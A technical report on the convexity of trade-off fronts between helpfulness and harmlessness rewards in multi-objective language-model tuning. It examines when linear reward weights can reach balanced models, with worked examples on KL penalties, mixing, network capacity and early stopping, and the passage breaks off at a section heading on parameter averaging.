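# Convexity of measured trade-off fronts between language model rewards

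## Trade-off fronts, linear weights and the test for convexity

A trade-off front, also called a Pareto front, is the set of best available compromises between competing goals. When a developer tunes a language model, the goals are qualities of its answers, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each point on the front is a pair of average scores. No available model improves on one of these scores without doing worse on the other. The usual way to choose a compromise is to give each quality a weight and maximize the weighted sum. This method can reach every point on a front that bulges outward, but if the front dents inward somewhere, no choice of weights reaches the points in the dent.

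### Tuning toward one reward, then toward two

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Viewed as this probability distribution, the model is called a *policy*. After its initial training, the model writes fluent text but often not the answers people prefer, so the developer tunes it further. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, for many such pairs, and the developer uses these marks to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores any response. In each round of tuning, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

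Without a brake, this loop tends to end in text that the reward model overrates and people dislike. The developer therefore keeps a copy of the model from before the tuning, the *reference model*, and charges the policy for moving away from it. The training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses written by the tuned policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact policy that maximizes the objective. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.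 If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by one point, the better response ends up about seven times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, but only about 1.2 times as likely when β is 5.

A second reward is useful when one score doesn't cover what people want. Zhong and colleagues asked their model about the different ways to steal a car. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined because answering might encourage a crime. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed the ways and added advice on keeping a car secure. Neither answer suits everybody. They argue that children need a very cautious assistant, while chemists know the hazards of their work and mostly want help.

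The developer can handle this by training one reward model per quality, or *reward dimension*. This requires separate labels for each dimension, which the dataset in the *Panacea* experiments has. Zhong and colleagues also explain why a single "better or worse" label is not enough. Each annotator privately weighs helpfulness against harmlessness before giving the label. Under their model, training on the pooled labels is equivalent to training toward the average of the annotators' weights, which may not match any actual person's.

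With two reward models in hand, the developer picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and trains toward

*w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness,

still minus the KL penalty. Setting *w* to 1 or 0 gives the two single-reward models. Anything in between asks for a compromise.

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and its average harmlessness on the vertical axis. The *attainable set* contains every point that the policies considered can produce. One point *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both rewards and strictly better on one. The points that no other point dominates make up the *trade-off front*, the upper right edge of the attainable set. The rest of this section assumes that training maximizes only the two average rewards. The next section adds the KL penalty back.

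### What a weighted sum can reach

For a fixed weight, say one half on each reward, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, which slopes down to the right at 45 degrees. Points with a higher sum lie on a parallel line further up and to the right. Maximizing the sum therefore means moving the line outward, without turning it, until it is about to leave the attainable set. The point where it last touches the set corresponds to the best policy for that weight. Changing the weight changes the line's slope, which is −*w*/(1 − *w*), and usually moves the point of last contact.

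If the front bulges outward everywhere, tilting the line from flat to vertical moves the contact point along the whole front. If the front has a dent, a line through any point in the dent leaves part of the attainable set beyond it, so pushing the line further out still raises the sum. Tilting the line to clear one shoulder of the dent exposes more of the other. As the weight changes, the contact point stays on one shoulder until a critical weight, where it jumps to the other.

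Optimization researchers have long known that weighted sums yield points from all parts of the Pareto set only when the Pareto curve is convex. Das and Dennis (1997) described this as well known when they gave a geometrical argument for it in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Points that some weighted sum reaches are called *supported* points. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that weighted sums generally recover only these, while other ways of combining the objectives can in principle reach the whole front. The argument also holds for three or more rewards, where the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give it in that form in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*.

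In this report, a *convex front* is one that bulges toward the upper right, so that the region on and below it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Read as the graph of a function, the same curve is concave in the usual calculus sense. Das and Dennis wrote about quantities to minimize, so their convex fronts bulge toward the lower left, where the best outcomes are. Rewards are quantities to maximize, so the best outcomes are at the upper right. Lu and colleagues also describe the shape of the region rather than the graph, and use "concave" for the dents in a front.

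Papers on language models often cite the limitation as a reason to give up linear weights, as Lu and colleagues do. *One Model for All* (2026), which is about controlling one model across several objectives, repeats that linear weighting often misses solutions in non-convex regions of the front. The geometry is sound, but it matters only if the front has such regions. Lu and colleagues point to the highly non-linear relation between a policy's parameters and its average rewards, but such a relation can still produce a convex set of attainable rewards. The next section gives conditions under which this set must be convex, with a proof.

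A perfectly straight front is a borderline case that also causes problems for linear weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with two actions, one with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 and the other with 0.8 and 0.2. A policy that randomizes between the actions can reach any point on the line joining the two. With equal weights, every point on that line is optimal, and with any other weights, only one end is. Every point is therefore supported, but no choice of weights selects a particular point between the ends.

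### The chord gap

Checking a measured front for dents takes a number that does not depend on the units of the reward models, since those units are arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues, for example, multiplied the outputs of their reward models by five to match the scale of a published one. The *chord gap* gets rid of the units. Rescale both rewards so that the model tuned only for helpfulness sits at (1, 0) and the model tuned only for harmlessness sits at (0, 1). The straight line between them, the chord, is then the set of points where the two coordinates add up to 1. For any other model at (x, y) the gap is

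x + y − 1.

A positive gap puts the model outside the chord, on a bulge. A negative gap puts it in a dent.

Suppose a helpful model has average rewards (2.0, 0.4), with helpfulness listed first, and a harmless model has (0.8, 1.6). Helpfulness then ranges from 0.8 to 2.0 and harmlessness from 0.4 to 1.6, a range of 1.2 points each. If a balanced model scores (1.5, 1.1), its rescaled helpfulness is (1.5 − 0.8)/1.2 = 0.583, its rescaled harmlessness is (1.1 − 0.4)/1.2 = 0.583, and the gap is 0.583 + 0.583 − 1 = +0.17. If it scored (1.3, 0.9) instead, both rescaled scores would be 0.417 and the gap would be −0.17.

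The sign shows whether there is a weight at which the balanced model outscores both extremes. At (1.5, 1.1), it beats the harmless model when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.417 and the helpful model when that weight is below 0.583, so it wins at any weight between the two. At (1.3, 0.9), it needs a weight above 0.583 to beat the harmless model and one below 0.417 to beat the helpful model, and no weight satisfies both. The balanced model also loses at every weight in the general case where x and y are not negative and x + y is below 1. Its weighted sum *w*x + (1 − *w*)y is at most x + y times the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*, and one of the two extremes always scores exactly that larger value.

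The gap is measured from the chord between the two ends of the front, so a curve can sit well above that chord and still have a local dent. For example, with rescaled points at (0.30, 0.95), (0.60, 0.62) and (0.95, 0.30), the middle point has a gap of +0.22 but lies below the line joining its neighbors, so no weight will select it. When a study reports many points, it is worth also checking each one against the chords between the others.

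The choice of endpoints can also distort the test. A model tuned for helpfulness alone may be less harmless than it could be at the same level of helpfulness. In another small example from Qiu and colleagues, two options both score 0.8 on the first reward but score 0.2 and 0.7 on the second. Putting all the weight on the first reward gives them the same score. If the worse option becomes an endpoint, the chord is too low and the curve looks more convex than it is. Every coordinate is also estimated from a finite sample of responses, so the gap between the curve and the chord has an error bar, which is calculated in a later section.

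### How deep a dent is, and what it costs

Even a shallow dent in the front often matters to the person choosing weights, because no choice of weights makes a point in the dent maximize the weighted sum.

A user who wants balance might judge a model by the lower of its two rescaled scores. Both single-reward models are worth 0 to this user. The model in the dent, at (1.3, 0.9), is worth 0.42, but no linear weighting selects it, so the user is left with a single-reward model and loses 0.42. If the balanced model moves to (1.39, 0.99), the dent almost vanishes, with a gap of about −0.02. The model still can't be selected, and the loss rises to 0.49 because the model is now better. If it moves to (1.41, 1.01), just outside the chord, the loss drops to zero, provided the user chooses a weight between about 0.49 and 0.51.

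A more ordinary preference gives the same result. A company might require an average harmlessness of at least 0.8 and, beyond that, want as much helpfulness as possible. The dented model at (1.3, 0.9) meets this requirement with a helpfulness of 1.3. Using linear weights, the company could find only the harmless model, which has a helpfulness of 0.8.

The user's loss depends on the width of the dent as well as its depth. The earlier point at (0.60, 0.62) has neighbors at (0.30, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.30). For the user who cares about the lower score, the dented point is worth 0.60 and the best reachable neighbor is worth 0.30, a loss of 0.30. If the neighbors were instead at (0.55, 0.70) and (0.68, 0.57), the dented point would be just as far below the line between them, but the best neighbor would be worth 0.57 and the user would lose only 0.03.

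Whether there is any loss depends on the user. Ceyhan gives the user a private value function and measures the loss as the best value among all feasible solutions minus the best value among the solutions that the available weighting rules return. The loss is zero for a user whose value function is the weighted sum. With equal weights on the two raw rewards, the single-reward models at (2.0, 0.4) and (0.8, 1.6) both average 1.2, while the dented model at (1.3, 0.9) averages only 1.1, so such a user is right to pass it over.

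Sending half of the prompts to the helpful model and half to the harmless one is also an easy way to reach the chord. The average rewards are then (1.4, 1.0), both better than those of the model in the dent. This helps only a user who cares about averages, because each answer still comes from one of the two extreme models.

### Hypervolume, sparsity and spacing

Studies of trade-off fronts rarely report chord gaps. They usually report summary scores for a whole set of points.

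*Hypervolume* is the area, or the volume with more than two rewards, of the region that the points dominate. With two rewards, this is the region covered by the rectangles between each model and a fixed reference point that is worse than every model on every reward. A larger hypervolume is better. *Sparsity* is the average squared distance between neighboring points along each reward, and *spacing* is usually the spread in the distances from each point to its nearest neighbor. Lower values of both are better and indicate a set of points without large or uneven gaps.

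The invented models above show why none of the three can detect a dent. The table uses (0, 0) as the reference point for hypervolume and adds a third front with better extremes.

| Single-reward models | Balanced model | Chord gap | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.4) and (0.8, 1.6) | (1.5, 1.1) | +0.17 | 2.25 | 0.74 | 0 |
| (2.0, 0.4) and (0.8, 1.6) | (1.3, 0.9) | −0.17 | 2.01 | 0.74 | 0 |
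| (2.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 2.2) | (1.5, 1.1) | −0.22 | 2.97 | 1.70 | 0 |

The balanced models in the top two rows are reflections of each other across the chord. Reflection preserves distances, so sparsity and spacing are identical for the bulge and the dent. Hypervolume falls when the balanced model moves inward, but it rises far more when the extremes move outward, and the front with the deepest dent has the largest hypervolume. The bottom row has the same balanced model as the top row, but its better single-reward models raise the chord above that model and turn the bulge into a dent.

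These scores disagree in the same way on measured fronts. In one comparison on a Llama 2 model, Zhong and colleagues tested their own method, a single model that takes the reward weights as an input, against parameter interpolation, which averages the parameters of separately tuned models. Interpolation had much better sparsity (890 against 5,333) and better spacing (90 against 276), but much worse hypervolume (519 against 840). Points crowded into a small region are close together, so good sparsity and spacing may only mean that a front is short.

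Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, found an even starker case outside language models, on a standard test problem in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against travel time. Interpolation produced almost perfectly even spacing, with the longest step between neighbors only 1.04 times the shortest, but its hypervolume was about a fifth lower than that of their own method because the points were not on the front. The paper also explains that equal changes in the weight can move a point very different distances along the front. With evenly spaced weights, the longest step in the treasure problem was 17 times the shortest. A sparse stretch of a measured front may therefore only reflect this uneven movement, in which case a finer set of weights would fill it in, whereas no weight would fill in a true dent.

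Zhong and colleagues describe the fronts they measured for helpfulness and harmlessness as smooth and convex. They report hypervolume, sparsity, spacing and a score for how well each model's rewards line up with the weights it received. None of these measures can detect a dent in a front, so the claim of convexity rests on how the plotted curves look.

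## When a front must be convex, and when a plotted curve can still bend inward

If a developer can pick at random between any two models, the front of average rewards cannot bend inward. Most published guarantees for linear weights build on this result. But papers on language models usually plot raw reward scores, while the guarantees for KL-penalized training cover rewards minus the penalty. A curve of raw scores can bend inward even when every model on it is optimal.

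### Flipping a coin between two models

If each prompt goes to the helpful model at (2.0, 0.4) with probability p and otherwise to the harmless model at (0.8, 1.6), average helpfulness is 2.0p + 0.8(1 − p) and average harmlessness is 0.4p + 1.6(1 − p). As p goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the whole straight line between the two models, reaching the midpoint at p = 0.5.

The combined system is itself a policy. Its probability for each response is p times the helpful model's probability plus (1 − p) times the harmless model's, and these probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. If the policies under consideration include every probability distribution over responses, they include this one. The attainable set therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex.

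When the attainable set is convex, every point on the front maximizes a weighted sum of the two rewards for some pair of non-negative weights. No attainable point lies above and to the right of a point on the front, so by convexity a straight line through that point separates the attainable set from the empty quadrant beyond it. The line cannot cross the quadrant, so it must be horizontal, vertical or sloping down to the right. Its slope therefore gives a pair of non-negative weights for which the point maximizes the weighted sum.

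A prompt might have three possible responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two rewards. If the policy must always give the same response, the front bends inward at (0.4, 0.4). A policy that can randomize could choose the first two responses with equal probability and average (0.5, 0.5). This beats the third response on both rewards, so the front no longer bends inward there.

The argument uses only the fact that an average reward is a sum of probabilities times scores. It holds however complicated the relationship between a network's parameters and its rewards, provided the network can represent the mixture.

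### The theorems for decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning state the result for a multi-objective decision process, in which an agent takes an action in each of a series of states and collects several rewards. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

For a finite process, Qiu and colleagues prove that the average rewards of all policies, including randomized ones, form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. They also prove that the policies that maximize a weighted sum of the rewards, for some strictly positive weights, are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. If a weight is zero, the maximizers can also include a policy that ties on the weighted sum but is worse on the reward with zero weight, as in their earlier example.

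Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that each corner of the front belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. The policies at neighboring corners almost always differ in their action at only one state. With two rewards, the front is a chain of straight segments between deterministic policies.

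For a language model without a KL penalty, each corner of the front is a policy with one fixed response to each prompt. Moving to the next corner usually changes the response to one prompt. With a thousand equally common prompts, each segment is then about a thousandth as long as the distance between the rewards of that prompt's two responses, so the front looks like a smooth curve though it is made of straight segments.

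*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the polytope result to long-run average costs. It also gives a way to reach a chosen point on the segment between two policies by randomizing only at the state where they differ. The probability must account for how often each policy visits that state. Suppose the target is halfway between the two policies, and the first is in the state 30% of the time and the second 10%. By the paper's formula, the agent should take the first policy's action on 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 75% of its visits. Similarly, in text generation, flipping a coin once per answer to choose between two models gives a point on the line between them, but flipping it at every token gives a different policy, which may not be on that line.

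Their paper also covers users whose preferences are not a weighted sum. If a user is always happier when one cost falls and the others stay the same, some mixture of deterministic Pareto-optimal policies is best for that user, and the mixture needs no more policies than there are objectives.

### Theorems that include the KL penalty

Zhong and colleagues adapt the mixing argument to language models. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that their conditioned model recovers the entire front, for almost every choice of weights, if the network can maximize the combined objective for any weights and its policies can represent every probability distribution over responses.

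They call these assumptions easy to satisfy. Taken literally, full representation is impossible, because no finite network can independently set the probability of every text of up to 512 tokens, the maximum length in their runs. But the proof also works under a weaker assumption, that for any two policies the network can represent some policy that does at least as well as their mixture on both rewards.

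The KL penalty also complicates the mixing step. In the proof, a mixture's penalized scores are taken to be the average of the two policies' penalized scores. The KL divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the two policies' divergences, so its true penalized scores on both rewards are at least as high as the proof assumes. This can only move the front outward, so the conclusion still holds.

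The theorem also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, although the mixing step can fail there. In a simple case, the objective for a pair is the logarithm of the better response's share of the pair's total probability. If one policy gives the better and worse responses probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the objectives are −0.69 and −2.30, which average −1.50. An even mixture of the policies gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, for a worse objective of −1.79. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead gives −1.39, which is better than −1.50. The DPO objective is a concave function of these logarithms, so averaging them always gives an objective at least as high as the average of the two objectives, and the front is still convex.

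Jiang and colleagues instead rely on hidden convexity. Their Assumption 1 requires a one-to-one change of variables that makes every objective, written as a loss, strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Each weighted sum of the losses then has exactly one minimum, which is Pareto optimal, and every Pareto-optimal point is the minimum for some weights.

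For a decision process with a KL penalty, the new variables are occupancy measures, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The penalized losses are generally not convex in the policy's probabilities, but they are convex in these frequencies. The one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures requires every state to have at least some minimum frequency. That is a strong requirement for text, where every possible opening of a response is a state and most of them almost never occur. The theorem also assumes a network flexible enough to produce the optimal probabilities, because the change of variables starts from the policy's probabilities rather than the network's parameters.

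Because the solution is unique, the problem with straight fronts also goes away. In the earlier example with two actions, suppose the reference model picks each action half the time and β is 0.5. With equal weights, the optimal policy still picks each action half the time. With a weight of 0.75 on one reward, the probability of picking the action that scores 0.8 on that reward rises to 65%, and with all the weight on that reward, it rises to 77%. Each weight now gives a different point, although the sweep no longer reaches the ends of the line.

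### Penalized scores always bulge

Under a KL penalty, these theorems describe penalized scores. Each model's coordinates are its two average rewards, with the same amount, β × KL, subtracted from both. Call these coordinates F₁ and F₂. Training with weight *w* maximizes *w*F₁ + (1 − *w*)F₂, so a small change of policy along the curve cannot change this sum to first order. It follows that

slope of the penalized front = −*w*/(1 − *w*).

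As *w* rises, the point moves right and the slope steepens from flat to vertical. For any rewards, the curve bulges outward everywhere, provided only that the policy reaches the optimum at each weight.

Raw scores leave out the KL penalty, which differs between models on the front. Each model has three coordinates: two average rewards and a KL divergence. Sweeping the weight at a fixed β traces a path through this three-dimensional space. A plot of raw rewards shows only the path's projection onto the two reward dimensions, and this projection can bend inward.

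Raw rewards also have a convexity guarantee, but it applies to models under a common KL limit. Any mixture of two policies within the limit also stays within it, so the raw rewards available under the limit form a convex set. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard result that a KL penalty with coefficient β gives the same policy as a KL limit. But the matching limit depends on the reward weight, so a sweep over weights at fixed β compares models that have moved different distances from the reference model.

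### The slope of the raw curve

With two weighted rewards, the formula for the optimal policy makes a response's probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × exp((*w*r₁ + (1 − *w*)r₂)/β),

where r₁ and r₂ are its two rewards. Statisticians call this a *tilted distribution*. Differentiating the average rewards with respect to *w* gives

change in average r₁ = (Var₁ − Cov)/β,

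change in average r₂ = (Cov − Var₂)/β.

Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of the two rewards among the responses that the tilted policy gives to a prompt, and Cov is their covariance. With many prompts, the variances and the covariance are averages over prompts. Dividing one line by the other gives the slope of the plotted curve:

(Cov − Var₂)/(Var₁ − Cov).

β cancels out of the expression, although it still affects the variances through the tilt. The weight also enters only through the variances and the covariance. The raw curve bulges if this slope gets steeper as the point moves right, and dents if it gets flatter.

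When the two rewards are jointly Gaussian under the reference model, tilting shifts their averages but does not change their variances or covariance. The slope is then constant, so the raw front is a straight line with a chord gap of exactly zero. Any skew in the rewards bends the line. Suppose the rewards are independent and both have a long upper tail. The slope is −Var₂/Var₁. Putting more weight on r₁ moves the policy further into the upper tail of r₁, where r₁ varies more, and out of the upper tail of r₂, so r₂ varies less. The slope flattens and the curve bends inward. Rewards clustered near a ceiling have the opposite skew, so the curve bulges outward.

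The formula also implies that raising the weight on r₁ lowers the average of r₁ when Cov is larger than Var₁. This can happen when two reward models measure nearly the same quality and the second has a much wider spread of scores. For example, if r₂ is always three times r₁, then at the same β, tuning for r₂ alone pushes three times as hard toward high r₁ as tuning for r₁ alone. The model at the r₁ end therefore does not have the highest average r₁, and a chord drawn from it is of little use for judging convexity.

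### Two yes/no rewards

A simple example shows both shapes. Suppose that a response can have or lack each of two qualities, such as containing a joke and citing a source. Each quality has its own reward, which is 1 if the quality is present and 0 if not. The reference model produces each quality at the same base rate, independently of the other, and β is 0.5.

The tilt multiplies the odds of each quality by exp(weight/β). Tuning for one quality alone puts a weight of 1 on it and multiplies its odds by e² ≈ 7.39. The balanced model puts a weight of one half on each quality and multiplies the odds of each by e ≈ 2.72.

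At a base rate of 50%, the odds start at 1. The single-reward models have average rewards of (0.88, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.88), and the balanced model has (0.73, 0.73). The midpoint of the chord between the single-reward models is (0.69, 0.69), so the balanced model lies above the chord.

At a base rate of 1% (odds of 1 to 99), the single-reward models reach (0.069, 0.010) and (0.010, 0.069). The balanced model reaches only (0.027, 0.027), below their midpoint of (0.040, 0.040), so the raw curve bends well inward.

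The difference comes from how a tilt turns odds into probability. For a rare quality, a full tilt adds 5.9 percentage points and a half tilt adds only 1.7, so two half tilts add less in total than one full tilt. For a quality that is already common, a full tilt adds 38 points and a half tilt adds 23, so two half tilts add more, because the full tilt's gain shrinks as the probability approaches 100%.

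With β = 0.5, the front switches from a dent to a bulge at a base rate of about 27%, where the balanced model sits exactly on the chord. In general, the switch happens at a base rate of 1/(1 + exp(1/(2β))). Stronger tuning (smaller β) lowers this threshold, so it can turn a dent into a bulge with the same reference model and rewards. With β = 0.1 and a base rate of 1%, the single-reward models score 0.996 on their own reward and 0.010 on the other, while the balanced model scores 0.60 on both, above the midpoint of 0.50.

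### The same models at equal KL

The balanced model in the 1% case looks bad partly because it stayed closer to the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.019, while each single-reward model has a KL of 0.077. If the balanced model also had a KL of 0.077, it would reach about (0.048, 0.048), above the midpoint of 0.040.

The table compares the same example in three ways. The balanced model has the same score on both rewards, so one number is enough.

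| Base rate | Scores compared | Single-reward models | Balanced model | Midpoint of the chord | Chord gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Raw, β = 0.5 | (0.88, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.88) | 0.73 | 0.69 | +0.21 |
| 50% | Minus the penalty, β = 0.5 | (0.72, 0.34) and (0.34, 0.72) | 0.62 | 0.53 | +0.49 |
| 50% | Raw, equal KL | (0.88, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.88) | 0.78 | 0.69 | +0.46 |
| 1% | Raw, β = 0.5 | (0.069, 0.010) and (0.010, 0.069) | 0.027 | 0.040 | −0.44 |
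| 1% | Minus the penalty, β = 0.5 | (0.031, −0.028) and (−0.028, 0.031) | 0.017 | 0.001 | +0.53 |
| 1% | Raw, equal KL | (0.069, 0.010) and (0.010, 0.069) | 0.048 | 0.040 | +0.29 |

Only one of the six comparisons has a dent. Linear weights still produced the model in that dent, since it is the optimal policy for equal weights at β = 0.5. A model in a dent cannot maximize a weighted sum of the raw rewards, but training maximized a different quantity.

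The coin flip between the two single-reward models shows why. It reaches 0.040 on each raw reward, more than the balanced model's 0.027, but its KL divergence from the reference is 0.051. After the KL penalty, it scores 0.014, while the balanced model scores 0.017. If the KL divergence reflects a real risk, such as text that exploits the reward model's errors, the balanced model is the better choice. If the developer only picked β by habit, the coin flip's extra reward is worth having.

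Linear weights can also reach that reward if they don't have to sum to one. In the 1% example, a weight of 0.81 on each reward at β = 0.5 produces the model at (0.048, 0.048). Weights of one half with β = 0.31 produce the same policy, because only the ratio of the weights to β matters.

The usual recipe fixes β and sweeps *w*, with weights that sum to one. To get the whole raw front at a given KL, the developer also has to adjust the overall strength of the rewards at each ratio. For example, with two independent Gaussian rewards of equal variance, the raw front is a straight line at fixed β but a quarter circle at equal KL, and the balanced model's chord gap rises from 0 to 0.41.

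The method of Shi and colleagues can also apply larger weights without new training, by combining models while they generate text. At each step, it multiplies together the next-token probabilities of the single-reward models, each raised to the power of its weight. The formula also includes the reference model, raised to the power of one minus the sum of those weights, so the reference model cancels out when the weights sum to one. In the example, the powers are 0.81 for each tuned model and about −0.61 for the reference model, which pushes the result further away from the reference. The method accepts negative weights as long as all the weights sum to one, as these three do.

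Zhong and colleagues tested a related change on their conditioned model, which they had trained only on weights that sum to one. They multiplied the weights by 8 in a task with humor, helpfulness and conciseness as the rewards. The model still gave readable answers that fitted the weights, while a comparable increase made parameter interpolation produce unreadable text. The test shows that a conditioned model can tolerate weights well outside its training range. It doesn't show that scaling the weights moves the model along the curve above, because they trained the model for this task on example answers, without a KL penalty.

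If a study reports the KL divergence of each model, readers can separate the two kinds of dent. A dent that remains after subtracting the KL penalty must come from the network, the decoding or the training. Jiang and colleagues report the quality and spacing of their language model fronts with and without the KL term.

### Networks too small for every compromise

The mixing argument assumes that a network can represent the mixture. When it can't, the true front can bend inward. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves this for small linear networks that learn several prediction tasks at once, with one shared layer and a separate output layer for each task.

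The shape of the front depends on the width of the shared layer. If the layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its best possible loss at the same time, so the front is a single point that any weighting of the tasks reaches. If the layer is narrower, the tasks must share its limited capacity. With a width of one, the network can keep only one direction in the data, and each task's score is the squared projection of its ideal predictions onto that direction. The attainable scores then form a union of several curved surfaces, and a balanced compromise can lie in the valley where the surfaces meet.

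Suppose there are three tasks, each task's ideal predictions form a vector of length one, and any two of these vectors have an inner product of −0.3. A network that serves one task perfectly scores 1 on that task and 0.09 on the other two. The best network that scores equally on all three tasks gets 0.35 on each, and no other network beats it on one task without doing worse on another. But on each task, the average score of the three specialized networks is 0.39. So for any weighting of the tasks, at least one specialized network has a weighted average score of 0.39 or more, and the compromise network never has the highest.

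Hu and colleagues show that the width-one front stays on a single surface exactly when flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can leave no two tasks with a negative inner product. In the example above, every choice of signs leaves at least one negative pair. With only two tasks, at most one flip is needed. The front is then an arc of an ellipse with no dent, so true dents in this model require at least three competing tasks.

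Hu and colleagues propose randomization as a remedy. If the developer chooses between networks at random, the mixing argument applies again, so the set of attainable average rewards is convex. However, the developer has to store several networks.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the task losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat more complex methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning settings. Hu and colleagues replied with the theory above and with experiments on a real dataset, where specialized optimizers found balanced solutions that linear weights could not. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that linear weights miss the non-convex parts of a front, but points to large experiments in which they perform about as well as the alternatives or better. It treats finding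 good weights, which can take several training runs, as the main open problem.

These positions are compatible, because a method can perform well on average and still miss a particular balanced point. How often this happens with large networks is an empirical question, and neither side's evidence comes from language models tuned toward several rewards.

In the linear setting, a wide enough network can also fit separate prediction tasks without any trade-off between them. But in language model tuning, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict over the same answer to the same prompt, so extra capacity removes the inward bends in the front without removing the trade-off.

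Capacity is probably a minor problem here. A mixture of a refusing model and a complying model is easy to represent because the first few words of an answer usually show which model wrote them. The network only needs to split its probability between the two kinds of opening and then continue each one consistently. Mixtures of models that differ subtly throughout a response are harder, since the network must infer from the text so far which model it is imitating.

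Developers often tune only a small add-on to the network, called a low-rank adapter, which further narrows the range of policies. In preliminary experiments by Zhong and colleagues, tuning a rank-4 adapter worked about as well as tuning all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. That is encouraging for any single choice of reward weights, but it doesn't show whether one adapter can serve every choice. Parameter interpolation has a separate limit, since Shi and colleagues prove that the optimal policy need not be among the blended models.

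### One fixed answer per prompt

Many systems do not sample from the policy. With *greedy decoding*, the system always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Qiu and colleagues show with a small example that linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal choices when policies must be deterministic.

Such missed points occur in practice. In small discrete environments, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compares linear weights with Chebyshev weights, which penalize the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With Chebyshev weights, the search found solutions in non-convex regions of the front, but linear weights still did better in one of the two experiments. Many weight settings led to solutions the search had already found.

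When a language model's scores are averaged over many prompts, the loss from using a deterministic policy should be small. Such a policy can't randomize within a prompt, but it can give the helpful response to some prompts and the cautious response to others. Under the corner-by-corner structure that Li and colleagues describe, adjacent corners of the front usually differ in the answer to one prompt. If rewards range from 0 to 1, those corners are at most about 0.001 apart on each reward over 1,000 prompts. Because the gaps are this small and maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards can reach every corner, a visible dent in a plot of averages must have another cause.

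The loss matters more for a single prompt or a handful of them. A user who asks one question gets one answer, and if they want the response with scores of (0.4, 0.4), no choice of linear weights will produce it.

Greedy decoding can also produce scores quite different from the average reward that training optimizes, which is taken over sampled responses. Shi and colleagues do have a guarantee for decoding. The response that maximizes their method's combined probability is also the most likely response under the reference model among those whose weighted reward exceeds a threshold, which depends on the prompt and the weights. This guarantee is for whole responses, and their method approximates it by choosing each token greedily. They note that this procedure doesn't define a sampling policy, so they can't measure its KL divergence from the reference model. Without that measurement, we can't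 check whether a dent in the front would vanish at equal KL.

### Training that stops early

All of these guarantees concern policies at their optimum, and training runs have a fixed budget. An idealized learner shows what stopping early does to the front. Suppose each small training step raises the log-probability of a response in proportion to its weighted reward minus β times its log-probability ratio to the reference model, then rescales. After a total training time t, the policy is the same tilted distribution as before, except that the strength of the tilt is

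(1 − exp(−βt))/β

instead of 1/β. With β = 0.02 and t = 10, the strength is about 9, where the optimum would have 50. The policy is the one that full training would reach with β = 0.11.

A small β therefore does not mean that the penalty can be ignored. With no penalty, the strength is t, so training time plays the role of 1/β. If every weight gets the same amount of training, the points trace the same curve as a sweep at a fixed, larger β, and rare qualities can produce the same dent in raw rewards.

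This is probably the normal situation. Zhong and colleagues multiplied their rewards by five, set the KL coefficient to 0.02, and trained for two epochs. At the exact optimum for that coefficient, a one-point difference in reward would make one of two otherwise equally likely responses exp(50) times as likely as the other. No real policy gets close to that, so the length of the run and the learning rate probably determine where each model ends up. Practical algorithms also follow the idealized path only loosely, and they can stall at different distances from the optimum for different weights.

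Stopping training runs at different stages can create a dent on its own. If the single-reward models are nearly finished and the balanced model is only halfway through training, the balanced model falls inside the front it would eventually help form. A simple test is to continue the balanced run and see whether both rewards keep rising. If they do, the dent is partly due to the training budget, and the developer can compare the models again once they have moved equally far from the reference model.

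## Fronts measured by blending separately trained models

Training a new model for every choice of reward weights takes a lot of compute, so many published fronts come from tuning one model per reward and blending those models, which yields as many points as anyone wants to evaluate. The blends stand in for the optimal policies of the last section, but the blending recipe also affects the shape of the curve. The recipe may make the curve bend inward even when the rewards would allow it to bulge outward.

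### Averaging the parameters

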